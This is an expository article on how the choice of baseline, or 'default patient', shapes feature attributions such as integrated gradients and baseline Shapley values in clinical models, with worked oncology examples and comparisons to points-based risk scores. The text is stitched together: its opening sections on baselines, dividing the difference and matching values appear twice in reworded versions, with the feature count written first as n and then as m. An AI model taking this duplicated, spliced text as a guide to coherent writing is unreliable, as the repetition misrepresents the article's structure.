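# Choosing the default patient for feature attribution in clinical models

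## What a baseline is and how it enters an attribution

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a predictive model. It gives each input a number for how much that input moved the output in one particular case. In medicine the case is a patient, the inputs are things like age, tumour stage and smoking history, and the output might be a risk or a recommended treatment. The numbers need a starting point, since an input can only move an output away from what it would otherwise have been. That starting point is a second set of inputs, the baseline, and someone has to choose it. (Clinicians often use "baseline" for a patient's first measurements. Here it never has that meaning.)

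An oncologist is deciding whether to add chemotherapy to a patient's radiotherapy. A model recommends chemotherapy with 80% confidence, and below the recommendation is a waterfall chart, which starts at one output, adds one bar per feature, and ends at another output. In this invented example, the chart starts at 35%. Spread to the lymph nodes adds 25 points, the size of the tumour adds 15, smoking adds 10, and age takes away 5, so the chart ends at 80%. *DITTO* (Wentzel, Attia and colleagues, 2024) describes a working chart of this kind for head and neck cancer, which starts from the recommendation for a "default" patient.

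The tumour bar's 15 points are measured from 35%, the model's output for the default patient. That patient also has a tumour, lymph nodes, an age and a smoking history, so the 15 points are for having this patient's tumour instead of the default patient's. If the default patient had a larger tumour, the bar would usually shrink, even though the model and the patient in the consulting room were unchanged. Every other bar depends on the default patient in the same way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the choice of reference as a question: "Compared to what?" The choice also matters in practice. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, tested popular attribution methods on tabular data, the rows-and-columns format of most clinical records, and found them sensitive to the baseline.

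Which baseline values make sense depends on the kind of variable. A continuous variable, such as age or radiation dose, can take any value in a range. An ordinal variable has levels in a definite order. The T category, which grades the primary tumour, and the N category, which grades spread to nearby lymph nodes, are both ordinal. N2 is worse than N1, though not necessarily twice as bad. A categorical variable, such as the site of the tumour within the throat, has values with no order. The lowest value is therefore a possible baseline for age and T category but not for tumour site, while the most common value is possible for any variable with a limited set of values.

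A default patient is a baseline that can be read as a single person, with one value for every variable. A developer can also use a baseline that doesn't represent a single person, for example by averaging over many reference patients or by feeding a network a row of numbers that doesn't describe anyone.

### Dividing up the difference

Let $f$ be the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the patient's $n$ features and $x'$ the baseline. An attribution divides the difference $f(x) - f(x')$, which is 45 points in the chart above, among the features. If the model is linear, with a fixed coefficient $b_i$ for each feature, the natural attribution to feature $i$ is $b_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

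Most models worth explaining are not linear, so their outputs can't be attributed by simply multiplying the gradient at the patient (how fast the output changes as each feature changes) by each feature's difference from the baseline. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, try this on a firm whose spending is the product of an amount, a price and an exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5. The method assigns them 18, 82.5 and 30, for a total of 130.5, but spending rose by only 86. The method can also assign too little. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no attribution even though it caused the whole increase. A clinical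 model whose predicted probability for a patient is already close to 0 or 1 would have much the same problem.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to add up the gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the patient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The factor in front of the integral is the difference between the patient and the baseline on feature $i$. The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ lies on a straight line between the two. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the default patient, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the real one, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is someone halfway between them on every variable. The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at that point. The integral averages this slope along the line, so the attribution is the difference times the average slope. Software replaces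 the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

The baseline Shapley value does without slopes. It descends from a rule in game theory for sharing a cost among players, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave this version its name. Start with the default patient. Switch the features to the real patient's values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each switch. Do this for every possible order of features, and average:

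$$\mathrm{BS}_i(x, x') = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\Big[f\big(x_{S \cup \{i\}};\, x'_{\text{rest}}\big) - f\big(x_S;\, x'_{\text{rest}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $S$ is a set of features that have already switched, with $|S|$ members. The expression $(x_S; x'_{\text{rest}})$ is a hybrid with the real patient's values for the features in $S$ and the default patient's values for the rest. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ switches too, and the fraction in front of it is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The method needs no gradients, so it also works for models built from decision trees, where integrated gradients does not. An exact calculation requires the model's output for $2^n$ hybrids, which is more than a billion at 30 features, so software often samples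 orders instead of using them all.

Both methods satisfy completeness, which means a patient's attributions sum to the model's output for that patient minus its output for the baseline.

- *Integrated gradients.* Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$; by the chain rule the attributions sum to $\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$.
- *Baseline Shapley values.* In any one order the successive changes lead from $f(x')$ to $f(x)$, so they sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, and so does their average over all orders.

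Completeness ensures that a waterfall chart ends at the right number. However, it fixes only the total of the attributions, not how to split it among the features, and the total depends on the baseline. If the chart had started from a default patient with an output of 78%, the attributions would have added up to 2 points instead of 45, for the same patient and the same recommendation. The other axioms in this literature do not help with choosing a baseline either. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that each method is the only one to satisfy a certain list of conditions, but both proofs take $x'$ as given.

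### When the patient and the baseline agree

If the patient has the same value as the baseline on some feature, so that $x_i = x'_i$, then integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values both give that feature an attribution of zero. In integrated gradients, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. In baseline Shapley values, the two hybrids in each bracket differ only in whether feature $i$ is set to $x_i$ or $x'_i$, so they are the same input and every bracket is zero.

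This proof assumes nothing about how $f$ depends on feature $i$, so the attribution is exactly zero even if the model relies on that feature more than on all the others together.

Sarpong and Commey consider $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets an attribution of one half. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. The first feature still matters as much as before, since setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

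A feature that has the same value in the patient and the baseline gets no credit, and it is hard to see what else a comparison could yield. If two patients have the same T category, that category does not explain why the model treats them differently. Sarpong and Commey list this property among the axioms of attribution, under the name "missingness". Sun and Sundararajan consider a method that lacks it, which attributes the change from zero to the patient and the change from zero to the baseline, then subtracts the second from the first. For $x_1 x_2$ with the baseline $(1, 0)$, this gives one half to each feature, including the unchanged one. They reject the method because it goes through zero and ignores how the function behaves between the baseline and the patient. It also adds a third reference point, which must be justified too.

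A bar of zero length can mean that the model ignores the feature or that the patient's value matches the default, and the chart looks the same in both cases. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks (2017)* traces this ambiguity to the fact that a baseline has to be a possible input, so some real input can always coincide with the value meant to represent "missing".

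Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe how this affects attributions for medical recordings. In oesophageal manometry, which measures pressure in the gullet, the sign of disease can be that the normal pressure wave is absent. Low values encode that absence, so with an all-zero baseline the difference $x_i - x'_i$ vanishes in the region a doctor would want highlighted. Their evidence is from images and signals, but the same algebra applies to patient records, where I expect exact matches between input and baseline to be much more common.

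## What a baseline is and how it enters an attribution

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a predictive model. It gives each input a number for how much that input moved the output in one particular case. In medicine the case is a patient, the inputs are things like age, tumour stage and smoking history, and the output might be a risk or a recommended treatment. The numbers need a starting point, since an input can only move an output away from what it would otherwise have been. That starting point is a second set of inputs, the baseline, and someone has to choose it. (Clinicians often use "baseline" for a patient's first measurements. Here it never has that meaning.)

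Suppose an oncologist is deciding whether to add chemotherapy to a patient's radiotherapy, and a model recommends it with 80% confidence. Below the recommendation is a waterfall chart, which starts at one model output, adds one bar per feature, and ends at another. This one starts at 35%. Spread to the lymph nodes adds 25 percentage points, the primary tumour adds 15, smoking adds 10, and age subtracts 5, which brings the chart to 80%. These figures are made up, but *DITTO* (Wentzel, Attia and colleagues, 2024) describes a working chart of this kind for head and neck cancer. The chart starts from the recommendation for a "default" patient.

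The 35% is the model's output for the default patient, who also has a tumour, lymph nodes, an age and a smoking history. The tumour bar's 15 points are for having this patient's tumour instead of the default patient's. If the default patient is given a larger tumour, the bar will usually shrink, although the model and the patient in the consulting room have not changed. Every other bar depends on the default patient in the same way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, frame the choice of reference as the question "Compared to what?" Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, tested popular attribution methods on tabular data, the rows-and-columns format of most clinical records, and found them sensitive to the baseline.

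The sensible choices for a baseline value depend on the kind of variable. A continuous variable, such as age or radiation dose, can take any value in a range. An ordinal variable has levels in a definite order. Examples are the T category, which grades the primary tumour, and the N category, which grades spread to nearby lymph nodes. N2 is worse than N1, though not necessarily twice as bad. A categorical variable, such as the site of the tumour within the throat, has values in no order. Age and T category therefore have a lowest value, but tumour site does not. Any variable with a limited set of values has a most common one.

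A default patient is a baseline that one can read as a single person, with one value for every variable. With other baselines, a developer may average over many reference patients or feed a network a row of numbers that doesn't describe a person.

### Dividing up the difference

Let $f$ be the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ the patient's $m$ features and $x'$ the baseline. The attribution divides the difference $f(x) - f(x')$, which is 45 points in the chart above, among the features. If the model is linear, with a fixed coefficient $b_i$ for each feature, the natural attribution to feature $i$ is $b_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

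An obvious shortcut for attribution is to multiply the model's gradient for each feature at the patient (how fast the output changes as that feature changes) by that feature's difference from the baseline. This fails when the model is not linear, and many clinical models are not. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, try it on a firm whose spending is the product of an amount, a price and an exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5. The shortcut assigns them 18, 82.5 and 30, for a total of 130.5, but spending rose by only 86. The shortcut can also assign too little. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient on the flat part is zero, so the shortcut assigns nothing to the one feature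 that produced the whole increase. Much the same would happen with a clinical model that is already nearly certain about a patient.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to add up the gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the patient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The factor in front of the integral is the difference between the patient and the baseline on feature $i$. The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ lies on a straight line between the baseline and the patient. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the default patient, at $\alpha = 1$ the real one, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ someone halfway between them on every variable. The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at that point. The integral is therefore the average slope along the line, and the attribution is that average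 multiplied by the patient's difference from the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of it.

The baseline Shapley value does without slopes. It descends from a rule in game theory for sharing a cost among players, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave this version its name. Start with the default patient. Switch the features to the real patient's values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each switch. Do this for every possible order of features, and average:

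$$\mathrm{BS}_i(x, x') = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\Big[f\big(x_{S \cup \{i\}};\, x'_{\text{rest}}\big) - f\big(x_S;\, x'_{\text{rest}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the set of all $m$ features, and $S$ is a set of $|S|$ features that have already switched. $(x_S; x'_{\text{rest}})$ is a hybrid with the real patient's values on the features in $S$ and the default patient's values on the rest. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ switches too, and the fraction in front of it is the share of the $m!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The method needs no gradients, so it also works for models built from decision trees, where integrated gradients does not. There are $2^m$ hybrids, more than a billion at 30 features, so software often samples orders instead of running through them all.

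Both methods satisfy completeness, meaning the attributions sum to the model's output for the patient minus its output for the baseline.

- *Integrated gradients.* Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$; by the chain rule the attributions sum to $\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$.
- *Baseline Shapley values.* In any one order the successive changes lead from $f(x')$ to $f(x)$, so they sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, and so does their average over all orders.

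Completeness ensures that a waterfall chart ends at the right number. It fixes the total of the attributions but not how to split that total among the features, and the total depends on the baseline. If the chart had started from a default patient with an output of 78%, the attributions would have summed to 2 points instead of 45, for the same patient and the same recommendation. The other axioms in this literature don't help with choosing a baseline either. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that each method is the only one to satisfy a certain list of conditions, but both proofs take $x'$ as given.

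### When the patient and the baseline agree

If the patient and the baseline have the same value for feature $i$ ($x_i = x'_i$), integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values both give that feature an attribution of zero. In integrated gradients, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. In baseline Shapley values, the two hybrids in each bracket are the same input, so every bracket is zero.

The proof does not depend on how $f$ treats feature $i$, so the attribution is exactly zero even if the model relies on that feature more than on all the others combined.

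Sarpong and Commey consider the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets an attribution of one half. Changing the baseline to $(1, 0)$ gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, even though the model uses the first feature exactly as before and setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

A feature that has the same value in the patient and the baseline gets no credit, and it is hard to see what else a comparison could yield. If two patients have the same T category, then the T category does not explain why the model treats them differently. Sarpong and Commey call this property "missingness" and list it among the axioms of attribution. Sun and Sundararajan consider a method that lacks it, which attributes the change from zero to the patient and the change from zero to the baseline, then subtracts the second from the first. For $x_1 x_2$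 with the baseline $(1, 0)$, this gives one half to each feature, including the unchanged $x_1$. They reject the method because it describes a detour through zero and ignores how the function behaves between the baseline and the patient. It also adds zero as a third reference point, which needs its own justification.

A missing bar in the attribution chart can mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the patient's value for it happens to match the default. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces this ambiguity to the baseline having to be a possible input, so a real input can always coincide with the value meant to stand for "missing".

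Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe this problem in medical recordings. In oesophageal manometry, which measures pressure in the gullet, disease can show up as the absence of the normal pressure pattern. Low values encode that absence, so with an all-zero baseline the difference $x_i - x'_i$ vanishes in the region a doctor would want highlighted. Their evidence comes from images and signals, but the same algebra applies to patient records. Exact matches with the baseline should be far more common there, because the T category has only a handful of levels while a pixel can take hundreds of intensities. Any patient who shares the default patient's T category gets no bar for it.

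### A score to work with

A model with two features is enough to follow all this by hand:

$$f = 0.2 + 0.1t + 0.1n + 0.1tn$$

Here $t$ is the T category minus 1, so that T1 counts as 0, and $n$ is the N category. The patient is T3 N2, so $t = 2$, $n = 2$ and $f = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0$. The score is invented, and higher values mean a stronger case for chemotherapy. It is not a probability and can exceed 1 (a T4 N3 patient would score 1.7). The last term makes the effect of each category increase with the other, so one step up in T category adds 0.1 when the nodes are clear and 0.3 at N2.

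Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values agree on this score for every possible default patient $(t', n')$. The slope with respect to $t$ is $0.1 + 0.1n$. Along the straight line, $n$ averages out at the midpoint of $n'$ and $n$. In the Shapley calculation $t$ switches either before $n$ does, with slope $0.1 + 0.1n'$, or after, with slope $0.1 + 0.1n$, and the average of those is the same. For the T3 N2 patient the attributions come to

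$$\text{T category: } (2 - t')(0.2 + 0.05n') \qquad \text{N category: } (2 - n')(0.2 + 0.05t')$$

The attribution for the T category contains $n'$, so the bar for the tumour depends on the default patient's lymph nodes. A clinician therefore cannot, in general, use the bar to see how much the model's output would change if this patient had the default T category and kept everything else. That change would be $(2 - t') \times 0.3$, which equals the bar only if the default patient is also N2 or, trivially, also T3.

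How far does the agreement between the methods extend? Sun and Sundararajan give the exact condition: the methods coincide if and only if the model is a sum of products in which no feature appears to a power above one, plus any functions of single features. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, reach the same "if" for common statistical models on tabular data, and show the agreement breaking for $x_1 x_2^2$ and for $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The minimum is another case. With inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients gives the whole change to the smaller input while the Shapley method gives each one half, and they think it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 as the Shapley figures for inputs 5 and 1, but going through the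 two orders gives one half each there too.)

A real clinical network will rarely meet the condition. Even the small score above would no longer meet it if we used the usual S-shaped function to turn the score into a probability. Feng and colleagues trained neural networks on 10,000 simulated cases from each of two known formulas and judged the gaps between the methods "not excessively big". That is mildly reassuring, but two invented formulas with at most eight inputs are weak evidence about a large medical model.

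### Why a patient has no black image

Sundararajan and colleagues asked that a baseline have a neutral prediction, with a score near zero, and carry no signal. When the score is near zero, the attributions sum to roughly $f(x)$, so one can read them as dividing up the output without considering the baseline. A near-zero score does not guarantee the absence of signal, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant". Attributions computed from that baseline might reflect quirks of the altered photograph.

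For a network that recognises objects, a black image meets both requirements. It contains no objects, and comparing an input with it comes close to comparing the input with nothing. Random noise also contains no objects, but they preferred black partly because it can give cleaner attribution pictures. They also used a black image for a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Geiger and colleagues object that darkness can itself be a finding in medical images, so an all-zero input is often "semantically meaningless".

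Both requirements are hard to meet with a patient record. For neutrality, the difficulty is that zero can mean different things. An object-recognition score of zero means "no elephant here", but a chemotherapy score of 0% is a confident recommendation against chemotherapy, and it seems at least as natural to call 50% the neutral output. On the log-odds scale, which many models use internally before converting to a probability, zero corresponds to 50%. A patient with an output "near zero" can therefore have either a clear recommendation against treatment or a score near 50%, depending on whether the developer explains the probability or the log-odds. There may also be no patient with a score of zero. The score above, for example, never falls below 0.2.

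Absence of signal is even harder to represent, because every variable must have some value. N0, which means no spread to the nodes, can reasonably stand for absence, and so can never having smoked. But the lowest T category in the example is T1, and a T1 patient has a tumour. An age of zero means a newborn, and no throat cancer model has been trained on newborns. For sex or tumour site, no value means "none". Feeding the model a row of zeros, which Haug and colleagues find is common, only hides the problem. If the developer has rescaled age so that the average is zero, then zero means a person of average age, and in a column that codes women as 1, zero means a man. The row of zeros may therefore well describe a default patient whom nobody chose deliberately.

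Whoever builds the chart must choose a value of each variable to represent absence. If a variable has a minimum, giving the default patient that value is the closest equivalent to using a black image as the baseline for an image model.

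## The lowest value as default: the patient with the least disease

One way to define the default patient is to use the lowest level of every ordered variable, such as T1, N0 and never smoked. The best argument for this rule comes from a remark by Sundararajan and colleagues that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without that cause. On this view, a clinician who asks how much spread to the lymph nodes adds to the case for chemotherapy would want a comparison with a patient whose nodes are clear.

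In the invented score, a T1 N0 default has $t' = n' = 0$ and an output of 0.2. For the T3 N2 patient, the chart starts at 0.2, the T category adds $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, the N category adds another 0.4, and the chart ends at 1.0. For a T4 N3 patient, each bar is 0.75. Every patient's chart starts at the same value and rises with severity, so a clinician who reads many of these charts can learn what a long tumour bar looks like.

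A missing bar also does less harm here than with other defaults. A T2 N0 patient gets 0.1 for the T category and no bar for the N category. Clear nodes add nothing to the case for chemotherapy, whether or not the model uses the N category.

The rule has a precedent in the economics of cost sharing, which is where integrated gradients comes from. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that attribution is mathematically the same problem as dividing a project's cost among its participants. In cost sharing, the baseline is fixed at zero demand from everyone, which usually costs nothing, so the participants share the whole cost. The analogy is imperfect for cancer because the score at the baseline, T1 N0, is 0.2. The bars therefore leave out a fifth of the T3 N2 patient's score, including whatever is due to having a throat tumour at all.

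### The resemblance to points-based scores

Clinicians have added up severity from a low starting point for decades. In a points-based risk score, the doctor looks up a whole number for each risk factor, adds the numbers, and reads the risk from a table. *Developing points-based risk-scoring systems in the presence of competing risks* (Austin, Lee and colleagues, 2016) attributes the popularity of these scores among physicians to their speed.

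The standard recipe comes from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, and Sullivan, Massaro and D'Agostino (2004) published it in *Presentation of multivariate data for clinical use*. Palazón-Bru, Carbayo-Herencia and colleagues (2016), in *A method to construct a points system to predict cardiovascular disease*, set out its steps. The developer fits a regression model, divides each risk factor $i$ into categories, and picks a number $W_{ij}$ to stand for category $j$, usually the midpoint. One category of each factor becomes the base category, with the value $W_{i\mathrm{REF}}$ and zero points. The other categories get

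$$\text{Points}_{ij} = \text{the whole number nearest to } \frac{\beta_i\,(W_{ij} - W_{i\mathrm{REF}})}{B}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the regression coefficient and $B$ is the size of one point. The Framingham researchers generally set $B$ to the effect of being five years older.

Apart from the division by $B$ and the rounding, this is the attribution for a linear model, $b_i(x_i - x'_i)$, with the base categories as the baseline, so a doctor who has filled in one of these score sheets has already worked with a feature attribution. Completeness also holds, up to rounding error, meaning that the total number of points times $B$ is the difference in the linear model's output between the patient and a person in the base category for every feature.

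The arithmetic differs from a waterfall chart's in two ways. One is the scale. Points add up on the regression model's internal scale, and only the final table converts them to a probability. *Lessons Learned From Cardiovascular Risk Models* (Sullivan, 2004) reproduces the Framingham sheet for men, which gives the ten-year risk of a heart attack or coronary death. Going from 5 points to 6 leaves the risk at 2%, while going from 14 to 15 raises it from 16% to 20%. A waterfall chart in percentage points shows changes in probability directly, so the same smoking history can produce a short bar for one patient and a long one for another.

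They also differ in how they treat interactions. On the men's sheet, smoking adds 8 points in a man's thirties but only 1 point from the age of 60. A non-smoker gets 0 at every age, so the sheet assigns the whole interaction to smoking. If a developer treated the invented score this way, with a separate column of T points for each N category, the T3 N2 patient would get 0.2 for the nodes and 0.6 for the tumour instead of 0.4 each. This split comes from one of the two orders that the baseline Shapley value averages. Assigning the interaction to one feature is lopsided, but it shows a smoker how far his score would fall if he stopped at his present age, which the averaged bar doesn't show.

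The resemblance supports the lowest-value rule less than it first appears to, because many of the base categories are not the lowest. The Framingham sheet uses the lowest category as the base for total cholesterol and systolic blood pressure, but its base for age is 40 to 44, and a man of 30 to 34 gets −9 points. For HDL cholesterol, where higher is better, the base is 50 to 59 mg/dL, with −1 point above that range and up to 2 points below it. Sullivan's instructions require only a "referent" category, with healthier people scoring below zero and sicker people above it. *Screening for carotid atherosclerosis* follows the same pattern and gives −1 for a systolic pressure under 120.

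Other developers do start from the healthy end, but they identify it by risk rather than by the lowest value. *Pre-Interventional Risk Assessment in The Elderly (PIRATE)* assigns zero points to the groups with the lowest risk, so a higher score always means a higher risk of death. *A novel score for predicting falls in community-dwelling older people* does the same, and its variables include how long someone can stand on one leg, for which the lowest value would describe a person who can't do it at all. In *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days*, the base is the "least unhealthy level" of each predictor, and a patient with zero points still has a risk of 2.49%. That patient is about to have vascular surgery, much as the T1 N0 patient still has a tumour.

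Sullivan's worked example suggests a useful variation, in which the default patient is the same age as the real patient but has the best level of every other risk factor. The example is a 65-year-old non-smoking man with a total cholesterol of 200, an HDL of 50 and an untreated systolic pressure of 130. He scores 13 points, 11 of them for age, which gives him a 12% risk. The sheet compares this with the 7% risk of such a default patient. Age would then get no bar, and the chart would divide up the 5 percentage points that the man and his doctor might be able to reduce.

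### Which way the bars point

If the model's output never falls when a feature rises, and the patient is at or above the default on every feature, no attribution can be negative. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's difference from the default by an average slope, and neither number is negative. Baseline Shapley values are computed by switching features from the default to the patient's value, and no switch can lower the output because none lowers a feature. When the default is the lowest level of every feature, all patients are at or above it, so the sign of the attributions depends only on the model.

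Bars that all point one way are easier to read because they can't cancel. If none is negative and they add up to 5 points, no bar is longer than 5 points. If bars can point both ways, a total of 5 could be the sum of one bar of +60 and another of −55.

The condition is plausible for a model that predicts death or recurrence, but much less so for one that recommends treatment, because doctors don't always treat more as disease gets worse. For example, a score for surgery that depends only on the T category might be 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 for T1 to T4, because surgeons hesitate to operate on the largest tumours. With T1 as the default, a T3 patient gets +0.3 and a T4 patient gets −0.2. The T4 bar combines a rise of 0.3 from T1 to T2 with a fall of 0.5 from T3 to T4, and the chart doesn't show the two separately.

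DITTO appears to have produced a bar of this kind. In a case study by Wentzel and colleagues, one version of the model recommended against chemotherapy during radiotherapy and listed the patient's AJCC stage, an overall measure of how advanced the cancer is, among the reasons. DITTO's default patient has the lowest staging, so a negative bar means that, on balance, raising the stage from the default to the patient's own level reduced the model's confidence in chemotherapy. (The AJCC stage depends largely on the T and N categories, so the negative bar may partly offset positive contributions from those.) The bar doesn't mean that chemotherapy is unnecessary because the stage is low. Wentzel and colleagues do list a "low" pathological grade as another reason against treatment, but a lowest-value default can't support that reading, because a patient with the lowest grade gets no bar and anyone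 else has a higher grade than the default. The reading would make sense only if grade is one of the ordinal variables that DITTO exempts from its rule.

### Scales that count up towards health

On some clinical scales, the sickest patients get the lowest scores. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, runs from 3 for deep coma to 15 for fully alert. The Karnofsky scale, which measures how well a patient copes with daily life, runs from 0 for dead to 100 for no complaints. The ECOG scale measures much the same thing but runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for fully active to 5 for dead.

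A hospital that records performance status on one of these scales could have used the other. Suppose the invented score drops by 0.1 for each ECOG step, because frail patients tolerate chemotherapy badly, and that each step equals 20 Karnofsky points. The T3 N2 patient has an ECOG status of 1, or a Karnofsky score of 80. The new term doesn't interact with the others, so its bar is the change it makes to the score.

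| | ECOG | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Default performance status | 0 (fully active) | 0 (dead) |
| Chart starts at | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| T category | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| N category | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Performance status | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Chart ends at | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both columns show the same model and patient. Performance status counts slightly against chemotherapy when it is recorded on the ECOG scale, but on the Karnofsky scale it counts as strongly for chemotherapy as the tumour does. This happens because the default is the lowest score, which on the Karnofsky scale means the patient is dead.

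The Mini-Mental State Examination tests memory and thinking and is scored out of 30. As with Karnofsky, higher scores mean better health. In the American Alzheimer's data used in *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* (Gryshchuk, Singh and colleagues, 2025), healthy volunteers average about 29 and people with Alzheimer's disease about 21. The lowest possible score is 0, far below both averages. If a model's predicted risk of dementia falls as the score rises, a default of 0 would make the score count as evidence against dementia in every patient who scored above 0, including those with advanced disease.

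In DITTO, Wentzel and colleagues apply their "lowest possible rating" rule to disease response, which has four levels, from progressive disease to complete response, and no standard numeric coding. Depending on which end gets the lowest code, the default patient's tumour has either grown during the previous treatment or disappeared.

A developer can fix these problems by choosing the healthiest level of each scale instead of the lowest number, but the bars may then no longer all have the same sign. In the table, the healthiest performance status is ECOG 0, and from there the bar can only be negative. For the bar never to be negative, the default patient would have to be as frail as possible. In a model that predicts harm, the patient without disease also has the lowest output, which is why the PIRATE developers could choose their base categories by risk. In a model that recommends treatment,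 the patient without disease may not have the lowest output, and the argument about blame supports only choosing the patient without disease.

### The minimum of a continuous variable

An ordinal scale has a fixed lowest level, but the minimum of a continuous variable is usually the lowest recorded value. That value may come from a very unusual patient or a typing error. It can only fall as the hospital adds records, so one new record could change every patient's explanation.

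In the model from *Screening for carotid atherosclerosis*, each mmHg of systolic blood pressure adds 0.022 to the log-odds. For a patient with a pressure of 145, the attribution is 0.44 when measured from the study's base of 125. If the lowest pressure in the records were 60, measuring from that value would give 1.87. If someone had entered a pressure of 0 by mistake, the attribution would be 3.19, which is more than the effect of being 60 years old instead of 40 (2.54). The model's prediction for the patient would be the same in all three cases.

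Developers of points scores have faced a similar problem, because they need one number to represent a category such as "under 120", which has no lower end. Palazón-Bru and colleagues report the Framingham advice to use the midpoint between the category's boundary and the 1st percentile, the value that only 1% of people fall below. *Development and validation of a hypertension risk prediction model* uses the 1st percentile itself, explicitly to limit the influence of extreme values. A developer could define the default patient the same way, so that a single wrong entry would hardly change it.

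Percentiles don't help when low values are unhealthy. A systolic pressure at the 1st percentile may be a sign of shock, and very low body weight or blood sodium is dangerous too. For variables like these, the value that represents the absence of disease is somewhere in the middle.

### Healthy controls as the reference

Brain-imaging researchers have instead based the default on measurements from people who don't have the disease. Chan, Yew and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating salient site-specific functional connectivity features and site-invariant biomarkers in schizophrenia*, trained a neural network to distinguish people with schizophrenia from healthy volunteers, using correlations between the activity of pairs of brain regions. The lowest possible correlation, −1, would mean that the activity of two regions always moves in opposite directions, which would not represent a healthy brain.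 For integrated gradients, they used the average of all the normal controls in the training data as the baseline, calling it the "clear choice".

Gryshchuk and colleagues made a similar choice for a model that recognises dementia from brain scans. Their baseline is the average scan of cognitively normal people, which suits a disease that shows up as lost tissue. The fluid that replaces the tissue is dark on the type of scan they used, so a black baseline would differ little from the patient's scan where the damage is. Geiger and colleagues found the same difficulty in recordings of the gullet. The average healthy scan has tissue in those places, so the loss registers as a difference.

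Gryshchuk and colleagues' average attribution maps highlighted the hippocampus for Alzheimer's disease, and the insula and frontal lobe for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, all regions where doctors expect damage. This is encouraging, but a plausible map doesn't show that another baseline would have done worse, and Gryshchuk and colleagues describe the attributions as a rather general indication of the important regions.

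Building a healthy reference takes considerable work, because it requires recruiting healthy people and measuring every model input in them, preferably with the same equipment. Chan and colleagues recruited local controls matched to their patients by age and gender, added data from three other sources, and built a step into their network to remove differences between sites. Gryshchuk and colleagues first aligned every scan to a common template, since an average of unaligned brains would be blurred.

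Matching matters because healthy people differ from patients in more ways than the disease. In the data that Gryshchuk and colleagues trained on, people with behavioural-variant dementia were 62 years old on average. The healthy controls averaged 64 in one of the three datasets but 74 and 76 in the other two, or about 73 overall. If the baseline scan pools all the controls, it shows an older brain than most of these patients would have without the disease. Brains shrink with age, so the comparison may understate how much tissue a 62-year-old has lost.

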